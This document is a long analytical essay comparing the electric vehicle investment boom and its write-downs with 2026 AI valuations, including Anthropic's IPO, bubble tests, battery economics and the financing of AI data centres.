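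Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD did much better than the other specialists. They were the only two that left investors with at least half as much money as the index. BYD was also the only specialist that started below ten times sales, which fits the rule that a high starting price leads to poor returns. Tesla fits the rule less well, because it started at 28 times sales and still beat the index by about one percentage point a year. But that result depends on the starting date, and an investor who bought at the peak in January 2021 did worse than the index. An earlier start makes an even bigger difference, because the specialists gained 363% between the end of 2017 and the end of 2020.

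Research Affiliates recommends that investors weight companies by a measure such as sales rather than by market value. In its test, $100 invested in a sales-weighted portfolio of electric specialists grew to nearly $110 by the end of 2024, while portfolios weighted equally or by market value fell to about $40. The sales-weighted portfolio still returned much less than the index. Research Affiliates sells investment strategies of this kind, so it had a reason to publish a case in which the method worked. The comparison also seems to leave out Tesla. If so, BYD had by far the largest sales of the remaining companies, and the result mostly reflects how well BYD did.

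Share prices fell in more than one firm's sample of companies. In January 2023, The Irish Times (2023) reported that Research Affiliates had counted 18 electric vehicle companies that had gone public since mid-2020, at values from $1 billion to more than $100 billion. Many had merged with SPACs, and those that failed did so for different reasons.

Nikola misled investors about a truck that could not drive, and its market value fell from $15.5 billion in August 2020 to $100 million at the end of 2024. Lordstown Motors faced a Hindenburg report and an investigation by the US markets regulator before it folded. Electric Last Mile Solutions collapsed within a year, and Canoo, which went public in 2020, lasted until about the start of 2025.

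Lucid had a real car and a rich backer, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, but its shares collapsed too. Before its SPAC merger, when it had not yet sold a car, investors expected the company to be worth $56 billion, which on Rivian's assumptions implies revenue of about $200 billion a year. Lucid planned to spend $10 billion over four years, according to Arnott and colleagues, and the merger was due to bring in $4.4 billion. It listed in July 2021 at $38 billion, sold about 6,000 vehicles in 2023 and was worth $9.1 billion by the end of 2024.

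SPACs made it easier to list weak companies, but investors also overpaid for Rivian, which used an ordinary IPO and did no better. In the third quarter of 2024, Rivian was still spending about $1.45 on production for every dollar of sales, and it needed Volkswagen's money to carry on.

### The stories behind the prices

Electric start-ups asked investors to believe that they could repeat what Tesla had done. By then, Tesla's management had begun to describe the company as something other than a carmaker. In 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he expected its energy business to become about as large as its car business. In 2022 he said its robots might matter more than its vehicles, and in 2024 he called Tesla "an AI/robotics company that appears to many to be a car company".

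Each new description of Tesla gave investors a larger market with which to justify its share price. At the end of 2024 the company was worth more than $1 trillion, although Research Affiliates judged its margins middling and its market share had stopped growing. Tesla is therefore weak evidence that an expensive electric carmaker can grow enough to justify its price. Some of the investors who supported its shares were probably paying for AI, so a fall in AI shares could still bring down Tesla, the one clear success among the expensive specialists.

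Part of Anthropic's pitch to investors is the customers it already has, which no start-up in the SPAC boom could match. Fried reports that nearly 2,000 of them pay at least $1 million a year. Half of the 500 largest American companies pay at least $100,000, and that is less than 0.1% of those companies' total costs, so they have plenty of room to buy more.

The rest of the story is harder to check. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's main business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. If the other labs have the same plan, they cannot all do it first, and investors who price several labs for success are making the mistake that Cornell and Damodaran described.

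### What investors were paying for AI in late 2026

Expectations for Anthropic's share offering fell during the autumn and then partly recovered. Investors expected a value of $2 trillion in August but only $1.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion by late October, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). On 17 November the company planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Demand exceeded the company's estimate, and two days later it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised the $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

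According to ABC News, Anthropic's first trades were at $111.50 a share, which briefly valued the company at $2.01 trillion. Part of the demand came from individual investors, for whom the company set aside up to 20% of the shares (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Goldfarb and Kirsch's fourth condition for a bubble, the presence of novice investors, may therefore apply to AI more strongly than it did before the listing.

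SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had set the previous record in June, when it raised about $75 billion. It was worth $2.1 trillion after its first day of trading and about $1.95 trillion by the time Anthropic listed. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic, but its share price also reflects its rocket and satellite businesses, so it is a poor measure of what investors think of AI.

On 5 November the main American index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2% during the day and AMD, a rival of Nvidia, lost 15%, according to Reuters. The index dropped by more than 10% in both October and November, which had not happened in consecutive months since 2008 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). On 2 December it was still 35.9% higher than at the start of the year (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*,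 2026), though anyone who had bought in early October had a heavy loss.

The SOX chip index passed 10,000 on 3 December and lost 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). 每经网's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), a Chinese news report, says disappointing sales at OpenAI triggered the fall. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal forecast for the quarter. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 4% to a record on 4 December, and investors seemed to treat OpenAI's trouble as good news for its main rival. In a big market delusion, by contrast, competitors rise together, as the electric specialists did in 2020. One day is weak evidence, but it is hard to find a similar day among the electric specialists at their peak.

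Anthropic's price-to-sales ratio depends heavily on which sales go into it. In August, Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, calculated that a value of $2 trillion would be 43 times the company's last disclosed revenue. That matches the $47 billion a year that Fortune gives as Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. By November revenue had risen to an annual rate of $68 billion and the price had come down, so the ratio at the offering was 22. The usual method divides by sales over the past twelve months. Because Anthropic grew so fast, that total was only about $35 billion to $38 billion, which gives a ratio of around 40. (Anthropic's sales in the last quarter of 2025 are an estimate here, from the quarters on either side.)

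*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a study of whether AI is in a bubble, cites revenue of $81.6 billion for Nvidia in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. The table compares these ratios with those of the car companies.

| Company | Price-to-sales ratio | Sales used |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional carmakers, January 2021 (average) | 1.2 | Past year |
| Tesla, January 2021 | 28 | Past year |
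| XPeng, January 2021 | 47 | Past year |
| Li Auto, January 2021 | 52 | Past year |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | 11 | One quarter times four |
| OpenAI, at its last known valuation | 17 | Annual rate in November 2026 |
| Anthropic, November 2026, at $83 a share | 22 | Latest quarter times four |
| Anthropic, November 2026, at $83 a share | About 40 | Past year, partly estimated |

The fairest comparison is of each company's valuation to its past-year sales. By that measure, Anthropic was more expensive than Tesla had been and somewhat cheaper than the two Chinese start-ups, XPeng and Li Auto.

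### How much faster growth excuses

Defenders of AI prices reply that AI companies have far more revenue than the electric start-ups had and are growing much faster. They are clearly right about the size of revenue, since Nikola and Lucid were selling almost nothing when investors valued them in the tens of billions. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was up 1,127% on a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A company that quadruples its revenue cuts its price-to-sales ratio from 40 to 10 without any fall in its share price. That takes less than a year at Anthropic's growth rate, but a little over six years at a steady 25% a year.

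But that reply applies only to the weakest electric car companies. Tesla and BYD had large and growing sales in 2021, and Tesla is a better match for Anthropic than Nikola is. Investors who bought Tesla shares at the January 2021 peak picked the right company in a market that kept growing, but they still earned less than the index.

Growth is also uneven and can slow quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third, as Nolan reports, and OpenAI's hardly grew in October and November. Anthropic's revenue is also easier to lose than revenue from long-term contracts would be. Most of it comes from customers who pay by the amount of text and data the models process, and many of them have made no commitment beyond the current year. Fried adds that the five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. By contrast,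 Anthropic's own contracts to buy computing run for years.

### Testing for a bubble

Wang and Chen aim to combine several ways of detecting a bubble, because each one can mislead. They start by estimating what a company is worth from its likely future cash flows. They then subtract the natural logarithm of that estimate from the natural logarithm of the market price, and call the difference residual exuberance. If the market price is twice the estimate, the difference is about 0.69. A large and growing difference is a warning, though it may only mean that the estimate was too low.

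Another group of tests uses past prices to look for explosive markets, where prices rise faster the higher they go, whereas in an ordinary market today's price is little help in predicting the size of tomorrow's change. The tests estimate this relationship over many overlapping periods and can date the start of an explosive phase. A related method looks for prices that rise faster than exponentially, with increasingly frequent swings. A newer version adds a measure of hype from news reports.

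Wang and Chen acknowledge that prices can rise explosively without a bubble. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in a year, and a share price that only kept pace with it would probably trigger a bubble warning.

They also propose checking that a data centre's yearly AI revenue at least covers the cost of the equipment divided by its useful life, plus running costs and a normal return on the money invested. Suppose a company spends $50 billion on a data centre, pays $5 billion a year to run it and needs a 10% return. If the chips last five years, it needs $20 billion a year in revenue ($10 billion + $5 billion + $5 billion). If they last only three, it needs almost $27 billion. Estimating the chips' life correctly therefore matters about as much as estimating demand.

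With this framework, analysts would sort each part of the AI industry into one of four classes, from a sound buildout to a fragile bubble. Wang and Chen call AI "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the best support for prices among the leading chipmakers, which already make large profits, and the most risk in the private valuations of AI labs, software companies that add little to somebody else's model, and speculative data-centre projects.

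However, they did not run the tests. They describe the data and equations that a later study could use, but their verdict is an informed judgement based on other people's evidence. They published it in May 2026, before the autumn falls, which only partly fit it. Neoclouds fell much further than Amazon and Alphabet, much as the verdict would suggest, but chipmakers, supposedly the best supported, also fell heavily.

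Even with a full set of tests, anyone who calls a price too high is relying on a model of what the price should be, and that model may be wrong. The economist Eugene Fama has long made this point, and Wang and Chen accept it. Damodaran's forecast for online advertising illustrates the problem. A steep rise also does not mean that buyers will lose on average. Wang and Chen cite a 2019 study by Greenwood and colleagues, which found that sharp rises across an industry made a crash more likely but did not necessarily lower average returns.

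Falling prices are just as hard to interpret. On 4 December Nvidia also confirmed that it would file its quarterly report late because it had found serious weaknesses in its financial controls, according to 每经网. Nobody can say how much of that day's fall in its shares came from concerns about demand for AI rather than about Nvidia's management.

Share prices are also a poor guide to whether a company can pay its bills. Lucid was still worth $9.1 billion at the end of 2024, but it depended on the Saudi fund's support, and its market value would not have kept its factory open if that support had stopped.

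## How carmakers and battery makers retreated

Established carmakers survived losses that would have bankrupted any of the start-ups. Alessandro Parodi of Reuters counted about $55 billion of EV write-downs by early February 2026. Semafor's *EV carmakers register $65 billion in write-offs globally* (2026) gave a higher total later that month. In March, Huang and Mo (2026) put losses at $73 billion in *12 Global Carmakers Scale Back Electrification Efforts With USD73 Billion in Losses*, and described their count as incomplete. John Murphy, a managing director at the advisory firm Haig Partners, predicted at least $100 billion, according to Axios.

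The totals differ partly because people count different things. Parodi included the $6 billion that General Motors (GM) announced in January but left out $1.6 billion from the previous quarter. The consultancy EY put write-offs in 2025 at almost €60 billion, according to Brussels Signal's *‘Money pit’: EV write-offs of leading carmakers hit €60 billion in 2025* (2026), but the article's figures for just five companies add up to €64 billion. Honda may explain the gap, because its listed €14 billion is close to ¥2.5 trillion, the most that Honda (2026) said it might lose over several years. The list therefore probably includes losses that Honda had not yet booked.

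In March 2026, Honda expected to book at most ¥1.27 trillion in EV-related losses for the financial year about to end. In May it reported ¥1.58 trillion, or about $10 billion, according to The Nation's *Honda posts first annual net loss since Tokyo listing amid EV setback*. The total included ¥521 billion for plant, equipment and intangible assets and ¥331 billion for cancelled development programmes (Quartz, 2026). Either the costs had grown or Honda had brought forward losses it had expected to take later.

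### What the charges paid for

Only part of this money was for assets that had lost value. The table breaks down the three largest American and European charges, using Stellantis (2026), General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2026) and Electrek's report of Ford's results. Ford and GM spread their charges over several quarters, so most of their figures cover only the last quarter of 2025.

| | Stellantis | Ford | GM |
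|---|---|---|---|
| Announced total | €22.2 billion | $19.5 billion | $7.6 billion |
| Amount covered by the next four rows | €22.2 billion | $14.4 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Cancelled models and devalued assets | €8.9 billion | $10.7 billion | $1.8 billion, with other non-cash items |
| Battery plants | €2.1 billion | $3.2 billion | No separate figure |
| Suppliers, contracts and similar payments | €5.8 billion | No separate figure | $4.2 billion |
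| Costs unrelated to EVs | €5.4 billion | None given | None |
| Cash part of the announced total | €6.5 billion | About $5.5 billion | $4.6 billion |

About a quarter of Stellantis' charge had little to do with electric cars. The company set aside €4.1 billion more for warranty repairs, because costs had risen and quality had fallen, and €1.3 billion for other items such as job cuts in Europe. The remaining €16.8 billion, or roughly $20 billion, was for EVs. Most of that came from cars it still planned to sell, but in smaller numbers. It wrote off €2.9 billion on cancelled products, including an electric Ram pickup, compared with €6.0 billion on platforms, the shared chassis and components that several models use.

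Denning (2025), in *Will Ford’s Massive EV Charge Be Another Dead End?*, pointed out that Ford's charge was larger than all the assets its balance sheet assigned to its electric division, Model e. This was possible because the charge also covered the break-up of a battery joint venture with the South Korean company SK On and the cost of ending programmes early. Rogelberg (2025), in *Ford writes down $19.5 billion*, expected most of the charges in 2026, while Bloomberg (2025), in *Ford to Take $19.5 Billion in Charges Tied to EV Overhaul*, expected most of them in the last quarter of 2025. Ford booked about three-quarters of the total in that quarter.

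None of the three companies gave a separate figure for idle factories, although they are among the most visible remains of the boom. Ford built a site in Tennessee for electric trucks but will now make petrol trucks there from 2029. GM switched its Orion plant in Michigan from EVs to large petrol pickups and SUVs. A factory that changes product keeps some of its value, but the company still loses years of output.

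Supplier settlements, cancellation fees and similar costs made up 70% of GM's charge in the last quarter of 2025, more than the lost value of its own assets. Suppose a supplier spends $300 million on tools to make parts for an electric truck and expects to earn the money back evenly over six years. If the carmaker cancels the truck after one year, the supplier has recovered $50 million and will ask for the other $250 million, which the carmaker pays in cash without getting any more parts.

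By mid-2026 GM's EV charges had reached $10.9 billion, according to CFO Dive. Quartz (2026) reported in July that GM expected to pay $7.2 billion of that in cash and had already paid $4.5 billion. Stellantis' charge was more than twice as large, but its cash cost was about the same. The size of a charge is therefore a poor guide to how much cash a company still has to pay. This would matter for an AI lab with long computing contracts, which could have few assets to write down and still owe billions.

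GM could easily afford its bill. Its car business generated $10.6 billion of cash in 2025, by the company's own adjusted measure (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Detroit's top carmaker just wrote down $7.6 billion on its EV business*). GM's shares rose by as much as 9% on the day it reported the charge, which investors had known about for weeks. Stellantis' shares fell by as much as 29% on the day of its announcement, because analysts had expected a much smaller charge and the company had confirmed its forecasts only two months earlier. Stellantis cancelled its dividend and got approval to sell up to €5 billion of bonds.

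### From forecast to cancellation

The companies had committed to this spending four or five years before they wrote it off. In 2020 GM promised $27 billion for electric and self-driving vehicles by 2025, and early the next year it set a goal of selling no petrol cars by 2035. OPB's *GM hit with $6 billion in charges* (2026) calls GM's plans the most ambitious of any American carmaker's. In August 2021 GM, Ford and Stellantis said they hoped EVs would make up 40% to 50% of their US sales by 2030.

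A carmaker that wants to sell an electric truck in 2025 has to choose its design, suppliers, production volume and often its battery plant several years earlier. A battery plant is cheap to run only near full capacity, so carmakers that built large plants for a large expected market had very high costs when fewer buyers came.

Government policy made the forecasts look safer. US buyers could get a tax credit of up to $7,500, and from 2023 battery makers could get a separate credit for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) of battery they made in the country. Under fuel-economy rules, carmakers whose cars used too much petrol had to pay penalties or buy credits from cleaner rivals. An EV that lost $5,000 could therefore be worth making if it saved the company $6,000 in penalties.

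Growth then fell short of expectations, and electric cars took just under 10% of the US market in 2025, slightly less than the year before, according to the IEA. Tesla had cut some of its prices by up to a fifth in January 2023, and Ford soon cut the price of its electric Mustang. Ford's Model e division lost more than $13 billion in less than three years, by Rogelberg's account, and most of that came before the tax credit ended. In early 2023 Ford expected the division to make a profit by 2026, but it now expects one by 2029.

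In July 2025 Congress abolished the fuel-economy penalties and set an end date for the tax credit. An electric car that had saved its maker $6,000 in penalties no longer did so. The credits that carmakers held to meet the rules immediately lost their value, and GM wrote some of them down. Fortune (2025) reported that Stellantis included the effect of the new law in a separate €3.3 billion charge that month.

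Buyers hurried to claim the tax credit before it ended on 30 September 2025. US electric car sales were almost 15% higher than a year earlier in the first nine months of 2025, then 45% lower in the last three. Ford's electric sales fell 61% in November, to 4,247. *The electric car slows down, GM closes battery factories* (Williams, 2026) reports that GM sold about 25,500 electric cars in the US in the third quarter of 2026, 62% fewer than in the same quarter of 2025. But the rush to claim the credit had inflated the 2025 figure.

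The large cancellations followed within six months. Ford announced its charge in December, GM in January and Stellantis in February. In March Honda dropped three electric models it had planned to make in North America, and it later froze its plans for EV and battery plants in Canada.

### Policy reversal or misjudged demand

In its filing, GM blames the slowdown in demand mainly on policy, citing the end of the tax credit and weaker emission rules. Constantin Gall of EY instead blames the forecasts. He told Brussels Signal that demand was proving significantly weaker than carmakers had expected, "particularly in the US and Europe". Axios combines both explanations, referring to clean-vehicle policies that "got ahead of consumer demand".

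In September 2025, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, warned that EVs would fall from 10–12% of the US market to 5% without the $7,500 federal tax credit. The share in the last quarter was 6–7%, close to his forecast. *Ford CEO Jim Farley said Trump would halve the EV market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) contrasts this warning with his later description of Ford's retreat as "customer-driven". The two statements are compatible, because many customers wanted an electric car only with the credit.

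Subsidies have strongly affected electric car sales in other countries. Canada's sales fell by more than 30% in 2025 after a national rebate ended, and New Zealand's fell by 70% in 2024 after it dropped a discount. In Europe, where the European Union had tightened its carbon dioxide limits, sales rose by more than 30% in 2025. But the first drop after a subsidy ends is partly due to people having bought early. US sales in May 2026 were 21.9% lower than a year earlier, the smallest fall since the credit ended, according to CFO Dive. That is probably a better measure of the lasting effect than the 45%, although high oil prices in 2026 may have supported sales.

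A loss of about a fifth of the market is too small to explain the charges. If the three American carmakers' 2021 goal had applied to the whole market and growth had followed a straight line, EVs would have made up more than 20% of US sales by 2025. New technologies often start slowly, so the plans may have needed only 15%. EVs had reached about 10% of sales with the credit in place and fell to about 6.5% without it. Measured against 15%, the shortfall was 8.5 percentage points, 5 of which existed before the credit ended. Measured against straight-line growth, the shortfall before the credit ended was larger.

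This calculation understates the effect of policy because a carmaker deciding in late 2025 whether to finish a factory cared about sales in 2030, and the emission rules that would have forced up those sales were disappearing. GM could reasonably have continued despite a slow market if it still expected the law to create a bigger one.

Competition was a third cause. Volkswagen took its €5.1 billion charge on Porsche's plans in September 2025, before the US credit ended. Honda admitted that in China it had failed to offer better value than newer EV makers. Chinese buyers wanted electric cars but increasingly bought them from local companies.

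Managers' explanations also deserve some suspicion. A chief executive who made the original plans has a reason to blame the government, while a new one has a reason to blame the previous management and take every possible loss at once, so that later profits look better. Antonio Filosa, who took over at Stellantis in mid-2025, attributed part of its charge to "previous poor operational execution". This incentive may have made the first year's charge larger, though it does not make the losses false.

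Policy explains the timing of the American retreat better than its size. Ford had misjudged demand and costs, so its plans were already unprofitable when policy changes removed its main reason to delay cutting them. GM has a stronger case for blaming policy, because it had become the second-largest seller of EVs in North America before government support ended. Even so, a company that builds for a market dependent on subsidies is forecasting politics as well as demand.

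Later charges are even harder to attribute to electric vehicles. In October 2026 Volkswagen reported a quarterly loss of €5.8 billion after it cut the value of its stake in Porsche by €6.4 billion, according to Associated Press' *Volkswagen posts US$6.5B quarterly loss* (2026). The report also mentions weak demand in China, US tariffs and the lower profits Volkswagen makes on electric cars. Adding the €6.4 billion to a tally of EV write-downs would include the effects of some of these other problems and count some of Porsche's decline twice.

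### Northvolt and the cancelled battery plants

Northvolt, a Swedish battery maker, failed even though customers including Volkswagen, BMW and Volvo had ordered more than $50 billion of batteries. Two former Tesla executives founded it in 2016 to give Europe its own supply of batteries. It raised about $15 billion through shares, loans and public support, and its largest shareholders were Volkswagen and Goldman Sachs.

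Northvolt's first factory, in Skellefteå in northern Sweden, had equipment with a yearly capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours (GWh). In 2023 it produced about 0.08 GWh, or 0.5% of that, enough for little more than a thousand cars. Battery cells are hard to make because they need thin, even coatings and very dry air, and a small fault can ruin a whole batch. A new plant may throw away much of its output for years while workers learn to control the process.

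Northvolt was planning more plants in Sweden, Germany and Canada when it announced a $5 billion loan package in January 2024, mostly to expand its Skellefteå plant. BMW cancelled a €2 billion order that June because the batteries were late. Northvolt cut jobs and dropped some of its plans, but new investors would not invest and the loan was no longer available for the expansion. When it filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States in November 2024, it had about $30 million in cash and $5.8 billion of debt. It filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025. In August, Lyten, a much smaller American battery company, agreed to buy most of the remaining plants and technology at a steep discount.

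Weak EV growth and cheap Chinese batteries made it harder for Northvolt to raise new money, but they do not explain why a plant with customers was almost empty. Its large order book showed only that customers would buy batteries if Northvolt could deliver them. Lenders to a neocloud with a long contract and a half-built data centre face a similar risk that the company will fail to deliver, although a data centre is easier to bring into service than a new battery process.

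Many battery plants in the United States never reached production. Three that companies abandoned in 2025 had a combined announced cost of about $6 billion. Freyr cancelled a $2.6 billion plant in Georgia and moved into solar panels. Kore Power gave up a $1.2 billion plant in Arizona that it had hoped to build with a government loan. Gotion, a battery maker with a Chinese parent, faced years of local opposition to its $2.4 billion project in Michigan before the state declared it abandoned. The companies had spent only part of these amounts, so adding the full figures to the carmakers' write-downs would exaggerate the losses.

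Carmakers with finished or nearly finished battery plants tended to sell their stakes to their partners. GM sold its interest in a plant in Lansing, Michigan, to LG Energy Solution, a South Korean battery maker, and Stellantis sold LG its 49% of a plant in Canada. GM also recorded $700 million in costs in the second quarter of 2026 to shrink its battery supply chain. It plans to close an older battery assembly plant at Brownstown, near Detroit, by the summer of 2027, according to Williams, though the plant supplies only a few expensive models.

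### Sales and battery prices after the write-downs

Electric cars kept selling while their makers wrote off factories. After the weak first quarter of 2026, global electric car sales in the second quarter were 4% higher than a year earlier, although total car sales fell. The IEA expects electric car sales to grow by about 10% in 2026 and make up 29% of the world market, up from 25% in 2025.

That growth forecast looks optimistic. Sales in the first half were slightly below the previous year's, so second-half sales would have to be about 20% higher to reach the forecast. Benchmark's count for January to October, which uses a somewhat different method, was up only 5%. Growth of 5% for the whole year would still mean record sales, but the slowest growth since the boom began.

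Sales figures also have weaknesses. In China, some dealers and buyers register new cars and immediately resell them as used, which helps them collect subsidies and carmakers meet their targets. The IEA cites an estimate that such cars made up roughly 4% of Chinese electric sales in 2025, or about half a million cars. In addition, more than a million Chinese electric cars exported over 18 months had not yet appeared in other countries' sales. Some were still at sea, but the gap is large enough to suggest that stocks are building up, and sellers may have to discount them.

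Batteries became cheaper for most of the same period, partly because companies had built too many plants. The average price of a lithium-ion pack fell 8% in 2025 to a record low of $108 per kWh, even though the metals in the batteries cost more, according to *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) by the energy research firm BloombergNEF. The firm attributed the drop partly to manufacturing overcapacity, fierce competition and a shift to cheaper lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells.

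The average price of a lithium-ion battery pack rose 5% in 2026, to $117 per kilowatt-hour. BloombergNEF calculates the increase from a 2025 average of $111, which is the earlier figure of $108 adjusted for inflation. The rise was only the second since the survey began in 2010, and packs still cost 92% less than they did that year, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

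Most of the increase came from outside the car industry. Prices rose 2% for EV packs, to $104 per kWh, and 23% for stationary storage packs, to $89, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Pack prices rose 16% in North America, where tariffs and the push for local production raised costs, but fell 4% in Europe, where Chinese suppliers were competing for orders. Packs now cost $145 per kWh in North America and $88 in China. BloombergNEF's Evelina Stoikou sees the small overall rise as a sign of a maturing industry, according to IT之家's *BNEF：2026年全球电池价格多年来首次上涨，行业走向成熟* (2026).

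The boom also made batteries cheaper, a gain that carmakers' write-downs don't reflect. About 13 million of the electric cars sold in 2025 ran on batteries alone. If each had a 60 kWh pack, and pack prices fell by the average amount that year, the drop saved about $540 a car, or $7 billion in total. Overcapacity caused only part of the price drop, and carmakers may have kept some of the saving. But the saving recurs with every new car, unlike the one-time write-off of a factory. In China, 70% of the battery electric cars sold in 2025 were already cheaper than the average conventional car, according to the IEA.

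Some companies gained where others lost. LG now controls plants that GM and Stellantis helped to build, and Chinese carmakers have taken many of the customers that older companies had planned for. But surplus capacity also hurts the companies that survive. Competition in China has reduced profit margins, and the IEA warns that thin margins are putting pressure on some battery makers.

### From car batteries to grid storage

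Demand for storage, which pushed up prices, also gave some surplus battery plants a new use. Utilities and solar developers use large batteries to store cheap electricity until people need it. BloombergNEF expected the world to install 45% more storage in 2026 than in 2025 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026*). Some LFP cells, the type most storage systems use, ran short during the year (陆, 2026, *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？*).

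Ford is converting its Kentucky battery plant to make storage units for utilities and data centres. It plans to invest about $2 billion and produce at least 20 GWh a year from late 2027. LG, which took over the plants in Lansing and Canada, already makes storage cells elsewhere in Michigan.

Converting a car battery plant to make storage batteries saves only part of the original investment. A company can keep the building, the power supply and the dry rooms, but many American plants had equipment for nickel-based car cells, and LFP cells need different materials and new or altered production lines. Storage packs also sell for less per kWh than car packs. At the 2026 average of $89 per kWh, Ford's 20 GWh would bring in about $1.8 billion a year, though American prices are higher.

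A subsidy makes the conversion much more attractive. Congress ended the credit for car buyers but kept the one for battery makers, which pays up to $45 per kWh and covers batteries for storage as well as for cars. On 20 GWh that could be worth $900 million a year, half of what the batteries would sell for at the world price. The credit also carries political risk, because Congress has tightened the limits on companies with Chinese ties, and Ford uses technology licensed from the Chinese battery maker CATL.

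Ford also risks being too late. Its new lines are due to start production in 2027, when BloombergNEF expects average battery prices to fall again. The shortage that makes storage look profitable in 2026 may be over by then, particularly if other owners of surplus car-battery plants also switch to storage.

Some of the battery factories that lost car customers now supply data centres, which use batteries for backup power and to smooth sudden changes in the electricity that AI chips draw. A large battery can also sometimes help a data centre connect to a crowded grid sooner. If AI companies stopped building data centres, these factories would lose those customers too. The effect on battery makers would probably be modest worldwide, since much of the growth in storage comes from power grids, especially in China. It could be larger in the United States, where tariffs keep out many Chinese batteries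 and AI companies are building most of their data centres.

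## How AI construction is paid for, and where lenders have pulled back

Amazon plans capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026, three times the electric vehicle losses that Huang and Mo counted at twelve carmakers. Alphabet plans to spend up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but AI accounts for most of the recent growth. The big hyperscalers spent roughly $380 billion in 2025, according to Chicago Booth (2026). *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) gives a forecast of more than $1 trillion for 2027.

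Contracts already cover much of the later spending. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg count cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Adding the labs' own commitments would count some data centres twice, because a hyperscaler pays to build a data centre that a lab then pays to use.

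### Four sources of money

Hyperscalers used to pay for most of their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. No lender has to approve that spending, and a data centre that earns too little leaves no debt to repay. But Chicago Booth expects the hyperscalers' capital spending to exceed their operating cash flow, and The Next Web reports that it already does at Alphabet and Meta.

Corporate bonds fill part of the gap. A company must repay its bonds from its overall income, whatever happens to the data centre. Hyperscalers sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. By July 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX had sold about $244 billion, more than twice their 2025 total, according to the Chinese news report *AI债务泡沫要破了？* (赵, 2026). Mills (2026) says in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile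 disconnects* that debt now pays for a third of AI capital spending, but the Goldman Sachs figure she links to is a prediction for 2027.

To get a project loan, a developer sets up a company that owns little besides one data centre. A tenant signs a long lease, often before construction starts, and the company borrows against the promised rent. The tenant gets a data centre without borrowing itself. US data-centre credit deals of all kinds came to at least $175 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025).

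The financing of Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana leaves little margin for error. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) explains that Meta owns 20% of the venture and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest. The venture borrowed about $27 billion, around 90% of the project's value. The finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh calculated that it would have $1.12 available for every $1 it owes its lenders, so it could not pay them in full if that cash fell by 11%. Meta's leases can run until 2049, but it can leave every four years. If it does, the data centre goes up for sale and Meta has to make up any shortfall below an agreed floor price, so the lenders are relying on Meta's promises as much as on the building.

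Neoclouds pay the most to borrow. Much of their debt is high-yield, which means investors demand more interest because they see a greater risk of default. According to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), CoreWeave pays about 7% on 96% of its debt because that debt is backed by contracts with customers that have strong credit ratings. Investors want 15% to 16% on its ordinary bonds, which pay for the next round of data centres. The higher rate adds about $80 million a year in interest for every $1 billion borrowed.

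CoreWeave also has to keep finding customers, because it leases data centres for 15 years or more but rents out the computing for shorter periods, as *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) explains. One of its loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it. It also cannot easily stop borrowing. *Companies Are Spending Billions To Build Data Centers* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that both CoreWeave and Applied Digital, which builds data centres, spend far more on construction than their operations earn.

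### Who loses if a lab cannot pay

The loss would fall on different people depending on who paid for the data centre.

| Source of money | Who has to repay it | Who loses if a lab stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's own cash | Nobody | The hyperscaler's shareholders |
| Corporate bonds | The whole company | Shareholders; bondholders lose only if the whole company gets into trouble |
| Project loans | The project company, out of its tenant's rent | Any company that signed the lease or guaranteed it, then the project's owners, then its lenders |
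| Neocloud debt | The neocloud | Its shareholders, then holders of its ordinary bonds, then lenders with a claim on its chips and contracts |

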